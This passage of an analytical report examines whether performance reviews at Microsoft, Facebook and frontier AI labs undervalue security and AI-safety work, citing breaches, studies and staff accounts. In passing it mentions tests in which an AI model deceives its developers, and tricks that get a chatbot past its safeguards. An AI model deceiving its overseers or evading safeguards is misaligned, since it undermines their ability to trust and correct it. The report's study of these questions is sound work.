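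In 2017 the security company CyberArk published the same flaw and demonstrated how to exploit it. Harris raised it again and got the same answers. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had used the flaw to steal data from US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The campaign is known as SolarWinds, after a company whose software let the hackers into many networks. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

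Former members of Microsoft's security response centre told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to fix flaws quickly, because their pay was tied to releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked at the centre for four years from 2016, said people in Azure, the company's cloud division, won promotion for "the next new shiny thing" and not for fixing "a bunch of security bugs".

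Microsoft did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson said that protecting customers was always its highest priority and that its assessment of the flaw "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". This defence has some merit. When CyberArk's researchers mentioned the flaw in a private chat of about ten security researchers from various companies, the others dismissed it. Microsoft's president later told senators that the hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

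Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, but three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the flaw at the time. His story is good evidence that Microsoft left a serious flaw open, but weaker evidence that performance reviews were the reason. The objections he remembers were about contracts, rivals and convenience, and a product manager with no prospect of promotion could have raised all of them. Warfield and his colleagues describe a promotion problem, but they saw the product teams from outside and offered no promotion records. Goedecke's explanation is that glue work is neglected because a company's leaders want less of it than the people who do it want, and this fits the case at least as well.

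### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the hackers had forged login tokens using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The Board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

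Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but it stopped altogether in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished a system to replace them automatically or set up an alert for old ones. The Board called this a troubling example of decisions that gave security too little priority. The Board did not connect the decision to anyone's review, but teams have an obvious incentive to put preventing outages ahead of replacing keys, because an outage embarrasses the responsible team the same day and an old key does no harm until someone steals it.

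The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. When the Board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. So even in security, a record with no incidents may only mean that nobody has looked in the right log.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also compared Microsoft with its competitors and found that they had safeguards Microsoft lacked, which makes it less likely that the breach only looked preventable in hindsight. Google, for instance, had automated key replacement wherever it could and had begun recording the tokens it issued so that it could recognise a forged one.

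The Board recommended that Microsoft's leaders publish a plan with dates, hold managers at every level accountable for it and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also wanted all cloud companies to create internal incentives for security. But the Board based its criticism of Microsoft's culture on technical and management decisions, and gave no evidence about whom the company promoted.

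### Security in every review

Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, had already told all staff in 2002 to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Former employees told ProPublica that product teams took the response centre's concerns more seriously at first, but that its influence faded. The Board also thought the company had drifted from Gates's principle.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote a similar memo in May 2024, published as *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told staff that if security conflicted with another priority, they should "Do security." According to GeekWire, this time the company also announced that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security, and it put a deputy security chief in each product group.

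The change for everyone else came on 5 August 2024, when security became a "core priority" that each employee had to set as a goal and discuss with their manager in regular reviews, held two or three times a year. One part of the goal was the same for everyone, and an optional part let people say what security meant in their own job. The head of personnel wrote that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise".

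According to an internal document quoted in Warren's *Every Microsoft employee is now being judged on their security work*, "delivering impact for the Security Core Priority" would be "a key input for managers in determining impact and recommending rewards". Warren reported that a poor showing could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much this could affect anyone's pay.

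The criterion solves one of the problems Reilly described. Fixing a security flaw in someone else's feature is no longer glue work missing from the career ladder, because security is now part of everybody's job. But the older difficulty remains because the criterion uses the word "impact". If Hanna worked at Microsoft, the form would always have a place for her to describe her filter, but she would still have to persuade her manager that keeping it equally good for six months counted as impact.

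Microsoft's guidance for technical staff partly avoids this problem. Staff were to consider security from the start of a design, follow established security practices and make products secure by default. A manager can check all of that without knowing whether an attack would have happened. But checking that people did these things doesn't show how well they did them, and managers in a calibration meeting may learn little from several hundred self-assessments that all mention secure design.

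In late 2025 Microsoft changed its reviews again, and reports disagree about whether it dropped security from them. An article reposted by Digitpatrox says the company removed its security and diversity priorities from reviews. TelecomLive's *Microsoft quietly make big changes to its employee performance reviews* adds that employees no longer had to answer questions about what they had contributed to either. But People Matters, citing the Wall Street Journal, says staff would set fewer goals and that security remained the only required one.

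Both could be true if Microsoft dropped the separate section and its question but still made everyone include a security goal among their other goals. Either way, the 2024 version lasted little more than a year. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) still named security as a core priority, alongside quality, and appointed a new head of security who reports to him.

### What changed at Microsoft

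Microsoft has published several progress reports on the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme it began in November 2023. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that April, and from two Microsoft pages on the July 2026 report: *Securing our future* (2026) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| What Microsoft reported | Figure | Kind of evidence |
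|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort by April 2025 | Equal to 34,000 engineers for 11 months | Activity |
| Full-time staff who completed mandatory training | More than 99% | Activity |
| User and device pairs with phishing-resistant login | 99.97% | Safeguard in place |
| Unused apps removed | 1.4 million | Safeguard in place |
| Serious flaws repaired in open-source software | More than 550,000 | Repairs |
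| Programme objectives that reached their target | 3, with 3 more nearly complete | Company's own assessment |

Training is the weakest evidence in the table. A requirement that 99% of staff meet can't help a reviewer tell a careful engineer from a careless one, and people can finish a course without changing how they write code. Microsoft also reported that satisfaction with its security course rose from 144 to 170 on its own scale, but this only suggests that employees like the course.

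The safeguards are better evidence. Phishing-resistant login blocks a common kind of attack whatever the employee thinks about security, and removing an unused app gives attackers one fewer way in. The safeguards also address the Board's complaint that Microsoft lacked protections its competitors had. These figures still don't measure breaches, and an attacker may need only one login from the 0.03% without protection.

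Neither page on the July 2026 report indicates whether breaches have become rarer or smaller. Attackers kept finding serious flaws. In July 2025 they broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. One incident, even one this bad, can't show that the reform failed, particularly as SharePoint contains a lot of code written long before the reform.

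Even a full count of breaches would be hard to interpret, partly because attackers were improving over the same period. Help Net Security reports that 24% of the intrusions Microsoft's responders investigated began with an attack on a publicly accessible application, up from 15% a year earlier. Microsoft also says it added more than 100 new ways of detecting attacks, and better detection can raise the number of known breaches, much as Lynch's repairs at Google raised his pipeline's bug count.

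The Board's findings suggest more useful questions to ask after each breach. Did Microsoft discover it, or did a customer? How long had the attackers been inside? Could the company establish how they got in? How many customers could one stolen key expose? If Microsoft's answers were better in 2026 than in 2023, that would be decent evidence that its security had improved, even if it had more breaches.

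Independent assessments are scarce. The Board wanted the US cybersecurity agency to check every year which safeguards the big cloud companies used and to publish the results. The government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, before they could examine what the reform had achieved. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* doubted Microsoft's claim that this was the largest security effort in history, because in 2002 the company had stopped development of its core software while it fixed security and this time it hadn't, but thought the company seemed sincere about doing better.

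The new review criterion is even harder to assess than the programme as a whole, because it arrived together with changes to executive pay, new security chiefs, compulsory safeguards and an enormous amount of engineering time. Software that can no longer use unapproved components will be safer in that respect whether or not anyone asks its engineers about it in a review. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these effects, and one would be hard to make because every employee got the new criterion at about the same time.

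### How security staff make their work count

*Nobody ever gets credit for fixing security problems that never happened*, an essay for security professionals, applies Repenning and Sterman's account of neglected maintenance to security teams. It argues from experience, without new data, that incidents, tickets and alerts leave these teams no time to improve the design of the systems they protect. Microsoft's response centre fits this description. Former employees said that it received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and had too few people to handle them. One said that staff learned to look for a way to mark each case "won't fix".

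Harris tried to get around this in several ways. He went over his colleagues' heads and posted a discreet warning on LinkedIn. On a visit to the New York Police Department, he persuaded a senior official to turn off the single login there. That may have been the most useful thing he did, but it gave a Microsoft reviewer little to count. CyberArk, which could publish, got public credit for the discovery and used its post to advertise a product. Outside researchers can build a reputation on a flaw that an employee has to keep confidential, and the same is probably true of faults in a lab's unreleased models.

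Security engineers have also developed more systematic ways to show what such work is worth. The most persuasive is to demonstrate an attack before and after the repair, much as programmers tested for the year-2000 bug. Hanna can do this with her filter, because a trick that gets a chatbot to write malicious software is easy to show to a manager. A colleague who worries that a future model will deceive its developers has a harder task. He can build a test in which a current model deceives its developers, but a sceptic can reply that the test was artificial or that the next model will be different.

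A demonstration doesn't oblige anyone to act, either. CyberArk's demonstration had been public for three years before the SolarWinds hack, and in 2019 researchers from another company, Mandiant, released tools for carrying out the attack CyberArk had demonstrated. Microsoft's managers could see the flaw by then, but they had other priorities.

Many companies also pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Microsoft (2026) says it has spent more than $17 million on encouraging people to report flaws responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly offered bounties for ways around their models' safeguards. A bounty puts a price on a flaw, and the person who sets that price is usually not the one seeking promotion. But the bounty goes to whoever finds the flaw, while the engineer who repairs it gets none and may even look worse for having missed it.

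Severity ratings make security fixes easier to explain in a five-minute calibration meeting. A widely used system scores flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they could do. A manager from billing who has never heard of login tokens can understand that someone who fixed a 9.8 fixed a serious flaw. Labs can similarly rate ways around a filter by how many kinds of harmful request they allow and how harmful the answers are, but no scale for this is as widely accepted.

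Ratings also depend on how someone defines what qualifies. A flaw that doesn't qualify gets no rating, and neither does the work of finding it. The response centre often turned reports away because the flaws didn't cross a "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition when Harris first came to the centre. Outside researchers made T-shirts mocking the phrase. By 2018 the centre had published a definition, but Harris's flaw still fell outside it.

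Time to repair is the simplest measure, and because the flaw is known to exist, nobody has to estimate what would otherwise have happened. It works well for Hanna, who can record that she blocked a new trick two days after someone reported it. It works less well when the fault is a tendency the model acquired in training, since a lab may not know whether retraining removed the behaviour or only made it rarer in tests. Someone also has to track the time, and a team that has declined to fix a flaw doesn't usually do so. Harris raised his flaw by 2017, for example, and Microsoft began offering a lasting alternative in 2022.

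AI may soon make repair figures look worse for reasons unrelated to the staff's performance. Microsoft expects several years in which people find flaws faster than they can fix them, Help Net Security reports. Suppose reports to a team double from 100 to 200 a month, and the team raises its repairs from 90 to 150. Its backlog then grows by 50 a month instead of 10, so a reviewer who looks only at the backlog will conclude that the team is failing, even though it is fixing two-thirds more flaws.

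All of these devices depend on someone finding a flaw. An engineer who designs a login system so that a stolen key is useless after a month has prevented far more harm than someone who patches ten bugs, but she has no exploit, bounty or severity score to put in her promotion packet. The Board's comparison of cloud companies suggests one way to credit her. Automatic key replacement was already an accepted safeguard and some competitors had it, so a reviewer could have checked whether Microsoft had it before any key was stolen. Frontier labs can judge some of their ordinary security work this way, but experts still disagree about which safeguards a careful lab should have for the newer parts of AI safety.

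## What do studies of AI ethics and platform integrity staff find?

The accounts from Google and Microsoft come mostly from a handful of people who chose to speak. Academics have questioned far more people who try to keep AI products from doing harm. Companies usually call this work responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims. Social-media companies also have integrity teams, which fight fake accounts, hate speech and misinformation. Like a frontier lab's safety staff, both groups often ask an employer to give something up now to avoid harm later, though their jobs are not quite the same.

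### What 161 studies report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The team began with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025 that were based on interviews, surveys or other direct study of these people. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each. That makes roughly 2,900 interviews, though some people probably took part in more than one study. Only two of the 161 papers reported a controlled experiment.

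More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe understaffed teams and deadlines, set by model developers or product teams, that leave time for only superficial tests. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. In some studies, participants said that many colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose better-resourced work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a similar shift towards rewarded work, but staff in these studies complained about time and staffing at least as much as about ratings.

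Recognition seems to have improved in places. Earlier studies found that companies rarely rewarded staff for keeping good records of how a model performs, but several recent studies found that this had become part of some people's performance targets. Records are also the easiest part of the job for a reviewer to count, and staff in other studies worried that record-keeping would become a box-ticking exercise.

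Many staff try to win leaders' support by arguing that responsible AI is good for business because it keeps customers' trust, protects the company's reputation and reduces legal risk. Deng and colleagues found that demand from customers and the prospect of regulation also helped win support. But several of the studies warn that a company persuaded by profit may do only what is visible or profitable. The argument is also weak when the harm falls on outsiders. If a fault would cost the company $1 million and everyone else $20 million, a $2 million repair would lose the company money even though it would benefit society overall.

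The figure of 120 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it. The field is also small enough that researchers can keep interviewing the same circle of people. The reviewers are part of that circle, since all nine had written papers that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft. More importantly, people in most departments would probably say that theirs deserves more staff and attention. To show that responsible AI is worse off, researchers would have to ask the same questions of other groups, such as designers and database engineers.

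### Work that evaluations missed

One of the 161 studies, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), included direct questions about performance reviews. The researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, finding many of them through other participants and excluding anyone whose job was purely research. Their questions included what each company's review system was meant to encourage, what it actually encouraged, and what kind of person it consistently rewarded.

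Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. This is glue work in Reilly's sense, and one participant said that many volunteers couldn't work out how to fit it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, some of them risking their careers, had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

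Having an official post didn't solve the problem. Most participants said they had no measure that captured what their work achieved, and many had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. Companies most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Some participants therefore argued that fixing a fault before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. That argument is sensible, but it depends on people believing that the fault would have caused trouble.

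Participants also said that companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Lynch's first promotion committee at Google similarly wanted proof that he could handle technical complexity. These incentives disadvantage an adviser whose best contribution is to recommend leaving AI out of a product, since that recommendation may fit on one page and involve no code.

The problem isn't universal, even in this small sample. A few participants had employers that treated responsible AI as part of their paid role or rewarded people for taking risks for the public good.

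When Rakova and colleagues asked what would help, participants wanted evaluations to take account of work that is hard to quantify. They also wanted product teams to have responsible-AI targets, and most imagined compulsory reviews before any new feature was released. At a separate workshop, several groups proposed a right to veto an AI system without being overruled.

These proposals address different problems. Better performance evaluations would help the person who checks a product, while a target for the product team would give the people who want to launch it a reason to welcome the check. A veto could stop a launch without either change, but a manager would still write the next review of whoever used it. We know from the interviews what staff wanted, but not whether any of these proposals would work.

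### Launch deadlines and personal risk

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at how people do this work without authority. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 worked on responsible AI and four on machine learning more generally. Many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

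Ali and colleagues call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win over colleagues one at a time. Product teams were mostly friendly, and hardly anyone objected to ethics as such. But staff still had to find the influential person on each team, ask engineers for help without asking too often, and avoid annoying anyone they might need later. One participant, Kate (all names are pseudonyms), rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This may well have worked, but it would also make her contribution harder to identify in a review, because the product team gets the credit for a better product.

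Launch deadlines were the first obstacle. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay its release. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support Morgan's team in delaying someone else's launch, and that people at the top had no incentive to do so.

The second was measurement. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, was on a team that had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to prove this. Without it, the company carried on as before, so the whole burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to prevent harm.

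The third problem was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in three months, and other staff lost relationships they had spent a long time building with product teams. Reorganisations probably make reviews less accurate too, though the study doesn't examine this. A new manager can read about a launch in the company's records, but is less likely to find out that someone talked a team out of a bad idea months earlier.

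Several participants felt that speaking up endangered their careers. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said it was risky to be loud about slowing things down. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Participants thought the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who might feel a stronger duty to speak up. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also reports emotional and moral fatigue among people who keep raising fairness concerns.

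The study is good evidence that staff felt exposed, but not that they lost promotions by speaking up. Ali and colleagues write that promotions are at stake because companies are likely to judge people by their contribution to the main business measures. They reasonably infer this from what participants told them about those measures, but they didn't compare the promotions of people who raised concerns with those of people who kept quiet.

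Some colleagues may not have known the ethics staff existed. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, but people like them sit in calibration meetings, where they can't speak up for work they don't know about.

### A product manager who wanted to ship

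Ethics staff told Ali's team that product managers had the power to make time for ethics work. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology companies. They also surveyed 303 people in several countries through a website that pays participants. The interviews and the survey were both about generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

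The interviewees didn't think they had much power. They saw themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with responsibility. If ethics staff wait for product managers, and product managers wait for executives, a risk can go unaddressed without anyone deciding to ignore it.

One product manager, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae was worried about AI products that nobody audits or tracks, but was also complaining about companies that stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed. The quote alone therefore doesn't prove that promotion leads to the release of unsafe products. Someone whose product is blocked without explanation can't get promoted and doesn't know what would make the product acceptable. A clear standard for passing a safety check would help both the product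 and Jae's career.

The survey comes closest in this research to measuring how common the problem is. Respondents could select any number of difficulties.

| Difficulty in using generative AI responsibly | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| None | 27% |

Of the 303 respondents, 112 blamed a lack of incentives, about half as many as blamed a lack of clarity. These figures are rough. The first and last rows add up to more than 100%, so at least a dozen people must have ticked both a difficulty and "none". Only half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Some may have been thinking about using a chatbot to write emails. Also, a company that gives people no incentive to be responsible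 doesn't necessarily punish them for it.

Smith and colleagues also asked about eight responsible practices. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to report six of them, including audits and adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Incentives had no clear link to protecting private data or to documenting datasets and models, which one person can do without much time or money. This fits the idea that incentives matter most when a check takes a lot of time or money. But companies that take AI seriously might introduce both incentives and audits, so the incentives may not have caused the audits.

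The study's largest reported effect is that company policies make adversarial testing 14 times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 5% of people would test without a policy, it implies that about 43% would test with one, between eight and nine times as many. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped recruit the interviewees, though the researchers promised them that the company wouldn't see the data.

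### Facebook's engagement targets

Reporting on Facebook, now part of Meta, shows more clearly how targets and reviews worked together. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) profiled Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the company's Responsible AI team. She reported that Facebook tested each new machine-learning model on a small group of users to see how it changed likes, comments and shares, and discarded any model that reduced this engagement too much.

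A former Facebook researcher told Hao that his team had repeatedly found that models designed to maximise engagement increased political polarisation. The team also proposed showing less depressing material to users who seemed depressed, though a Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of this proposal. The researcher said leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement. Reviews and pay depended on completing projects successfully, so employees learned to drop projects that met resistance and to work on what their superiors wanted.

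The researcher risked spending half a year on work that leaders would then reject. A better description of prevented harm in his self-assessment wouldn't have removed that risk. This differs from a simple preference for launches, because his proposal would have produced something new, with a date and an owner, and so might have looked good in a review if leaders had approved it.

The Responsible AI team mostly worked on bias. In a passage quoted by the blogger Gruber (2021), Hao concluded that the team had made no progress against misinformation and hate speech because it had never made them its main focus, and that it would have been "set up for failure" if it had tried. Her article is therefore stronger evidence about what Facebook wanted than about whether reviewers overlooked good work. As with Harris's login flaw at Microsoft, leaders knew about the proposed change and didn't want to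 accept its downsides.

Two weeks later, Representative Debbie Dingell cited Hao's investigation when she questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Congress. MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (2021) reports that she asked him about his earlier claim that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. Zuckerberg told the hearing that people might click on misinformation in the short term, but that it was bad for Facebook's business. Even if he was right about the business over ten years, an employee could still have had good reason to worry about engagement over the next six months.

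### Sophie Zhang and the fake political accounts

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, joined Facebook in 2018 to work on fake engagement, such as likes from accounts that didn't belong to real people. Most of it was unrelated to politics, but she later found networks of fake accounts and pages that supported political leaders, including the president of Honduras and the ruling party of Azerbaijan. She described this in a farewell memo, which BuzzFeed News reported in September 2020, and in interviews with *The Guardian* the next year.

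Political manipulation was outside Zhang's assigned job, and she had to persuade other teams to act on what she found. Facebook took almost a year to remove the Honduran network and more than a year to remove the Azerbaijani one. Zhang says managers told her to concentrate on her assigned work. The company dismissed her in September 2020 for poor performance.

Facebook disputed Zhang's picture of its priorities. A spokesperson said the company had specialised teams for this kind of abuse and had already removed more than 100 coordinated networks. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said that Zhang was describing fake likes, that Facebook routinely removed these automatically, and that they were not among the most urgent threats.

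Both sides could be right about her review. If her job was to reduce the total amount of fake engagement, removing a few thousand fake supporters of one president would hardly change the figures, and a manager could fairly say that she had neglected her main task. But Facebook eventually removed both networks under its own rules, so it accepted that somebody should do this work. It had assigned the work to nobody in particular, or to teams that were too busy, and when she did it, Facebook judged her on something else.

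Zhang's case is the clearest in this section because we know what she did, how long Facebook took to act and what happened to her career. But it is only one case, and Facebook hasn't published her performance reviews. Outsiders can't tell how well she did the rest of her job or how Facebook treated colleagues who kept to their assigned work.

### How to compare promotion rates

None of the studies described here compares the promotion rates of responsible-AI staff with those of similar colleagues. The interviews can't provide that comparison, because we don't know how the people who agreed to talk differ from the rest. Unhappy staff may be keener to take part, while those with the worst experiences may have signed agreements not to discuss them. Researchers can also miss people who gave up on the work. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed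 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 people, some of whom they found through their own network. They wanted to know what skills the jobs required, so it made sense to choose people who still held them, but we can't learn from those interviews who left because of a missed promotion.

A proper comparison would need a company's personnel records. Researchers would have to match safety staff with colleagues at the same level, in the same kind of job and with similar time since their last promotion. They should classify people by how they spend their time, because job titles wouldn't identify Rakova's volunteers or an engineer like Zhang. They would also have to follow everyone from the start, including people who later resigned or moved to a product team.

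Comparing promotion rates would require a large sample. Suppose 15% of ordinary engineers are promoted each year, the rate GitLab uses as a guideline, but only 10% of matched safety engineers are. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 690 person-years of records for each group. A lab with 100 safety engineers would take almost seven years to accumulate that many. If the true gap were 15% against 13%, researchers would need about 4,700 person-years per group, which probably means combining records from several companies.

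The records should also show where people drop out. If managers put forward 18 of every 100 product engineers and 12 of every 100 safety engineers, and committees promoted 15 and 10 of them, the committees would be approving both groups at the same rate, 83%. The company would then need to find out why fewer safety engineers were put forward. They might have seen colleagues fail and stopped trying, or they might care less about promotion. Interviews would then be useful, because researchers would know whom to ask and what to ask about.

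Even a good comparison at a social-media company might not apply to a frontier lab. Fairness and moderation staff can often measure the harm they work on, for example by comparing a model's error rates for men and women, so reviewers should find it easier to credit them than someone working to prevent a catastrophe. But safety researchers at a lab often have official roles and papers to show, unlike the volunteers in Rakova's study. Labs would therefore have to compare their own staff, and count the people who publish research separately from those who maintain filters.

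## What is known about reviews and safety careers inside frontier labs?

Outsiders have no promotion records from frontier labs, so they must infer how the labs treat safety staff from interviews with managers, reports about pay and statements by employees, many of whom had already left. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may judge their staff quite differently.

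### How people rise at OpenAI

Hanna's half-yearly review cycle would be unusual among the engineers who build ChatGPT. Their head of engineering, Sulman Choudhry, described OpenAI's approach to the newsletter writer Ojstersek in *Inside OpenAI* (2026). Managers give feedback throughout the year, mostly in one-to-one meetings, and sometimes cancel the formal review or treat it as a formality. They still calibrate, but in small sessions that might cover only the engineers who joined in the past 90 days, or only the most senior ones. An engineer who consistently works at the next level can move up at any time of year. Managers also try to recognise good work promptly.

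Quick recognition and promotion without fixed dates could suit Hanna. If she blocks a new attack, her manager can give her credit that week, while people still remember why it was hard. She also has less reason to skip a check just before a promotion decision. But quick recognition suits a launch even better, because everyone sees a launch on the day, while the value of a careful design may not be clear for years.

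Without a formal review cycle, an engineer in her third year who is neither new nor very senior might also be overlooked. A formal cycle requires her manager to write something about everyone. Choudhry's two examples of calibration sessions would both leave her out, though his managers may well hold others.

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, helped to launch the coding agent Codex, and left on good terms. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he writes that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. He says many of them were bad at company presentations or office politics, which he thinks mattered less there than at other companies. If he is right, Hanna's prospects would depend less on how well her manager argues in a meeting. He adds in a footnote that OpenAI had started hiring many senior leaders from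 outside, so this may already have been changing.

French-Owen says researchers largely chose their own problems, and that work people considered boring or "solved" probably wouldn't get done. Under this system, researchers would readily study a model that deceives its developers in some strange new way, but they probably wouldn't retest last year's filter against last year's attacks, even though an old attack can start working again when the model changes. French-Owen was writing about research in general, so applying this to safety is an inference.

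When OpenAI's Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the ChatGPT managers and had two the next day. French-Owen doesn't say what work the two engineers set aside. The team built the whole product in seven weeks, and he worked until 11 or midnight most nights. He calls the launch one of the highlights of his career.

The company also grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year. By then, French-Owen had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. If Hanna had talked a team out of a dangerous design two years earlier, most of the people who might now judge her would not have been there.

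French-Owen thought OpenAI's critics underestimated how much safety work went on. He saw many people working on it, and they paid more attention to practical risks, such as self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as a model that seeks power. OpenAI didn't publish most of this work, and he thought it should publish more. The people who did the unpublished work therefore can't use it to build a reputation outside the company.

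He worked on a product and doesn't describe how OpenAI reviewed safety staff. His account is good evidence that OpenAI admired people who built things fast, but it doesn't show that it penalised people who slowed things down.

### Bonuses and shares

In August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 people in technical research and engineering, roughly a third of its workforce. The bonuses ranged from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, depending on performance, seniority and role, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI offers millions in bonuses to 1,000 staff amid AI talent race* (Mukherjee, 2025). OpenAI would pay them in quarterly instalments over two years.

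Meta had been hiring away OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI gave these bonuses at least partly to keep the rest, though it was also releasing GPT-5 at the time. The size of a bonus may therefore have depended partly on what a rival would have paid that person. Safety researchers with technical posts presumably qualified, but policy advisers and programme managers on the same teams may not have. Mukherjee gives no breakdown by team, so we can't tell whether safety researchers got as much as equally senior colleagues who trained GPT-5.

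Ordinary pay was also very high. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, about six times Google's average when it went public, adjusted for inflation. In August, Fortune (2026) reported base salaries of more than $400,000 at Anthropic. Neither figure is specific to safety staff.

Pay on this scale might weaken the effect of promotion. Someone with several million dollars in shares has less reason to chase a raise of $60,000 a year, the figure in the earlier example about Hanna. But promotion could still influence what they work on if they want the larger team or extra computing power that comes with seniority.

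One more safety check by Hanna would hardly change the share price, but executives have much more influence over a company's value. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Anthropic's executives get most of their target pay in equity, which they receive in stages if they stay. The awards granted in 2026 also depend on a commercial milestone, which is that the registration for Anthropic's stock market listing takes effect. Microsoft, in contrast, tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress in security. Anthropic's executives still have a financial reason to avoid a disaster, because it would probably wipe out much of the value of their shares, but that loss wouldn't reflect the harm to outsiders.

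Outsiders can't count promotions by looking at job titles. OpenAI and Anthropic both call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff" regardless of level, so an engineer who has had that title for four years may have been promoted twice or not at all. An OpenAI job advert for a pay analyst lists separate pay programmes for promotion, recognition and retention, but doesn't show how safety staff fare in them.

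More is public about the general rules at Google and Meta, whose GRAD and Checkpoint systems cover far more than their AI labs. These rules leave a lot to the manager's judgment. An employee who spends six months finding reasons not to release a model could get a good or a bad rating on either company's scale, depending on whether the manager counts this work as impact.

### Four complaints from safety staff

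Safety staff who criticise their labs complain about different things, though people often group them together. Some of their complaints have little to do with performance reviews.

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future models smarter than people, until he resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats his charge that the company was neglecting safety to build "shiny products".

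A shortage of computing power can damage careers even if every reviewer values safety. Suppose an experiment takes four weeks with enough computing power and eight weeks with half as much. With the smaller amount, a researcher could finish only three experiments in half a year instead of six. Her promotion packet would look half as good, and a fair-minded committee might turn her down without realising that the company had caused the shortfall.

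A second complaint, found in testimonies associated with the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, is that caution earns people less esteem. Reuters reported the testimonies in September 2026. Low esteem could easily affect peer feedback, and through it ratings, but someone would have to check whether it does, because people can grumble about a colleague who keeps raising problems and still vote to promote her.

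David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted by Mint, he objected to the company's culture and wrote that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thought its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they came up. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

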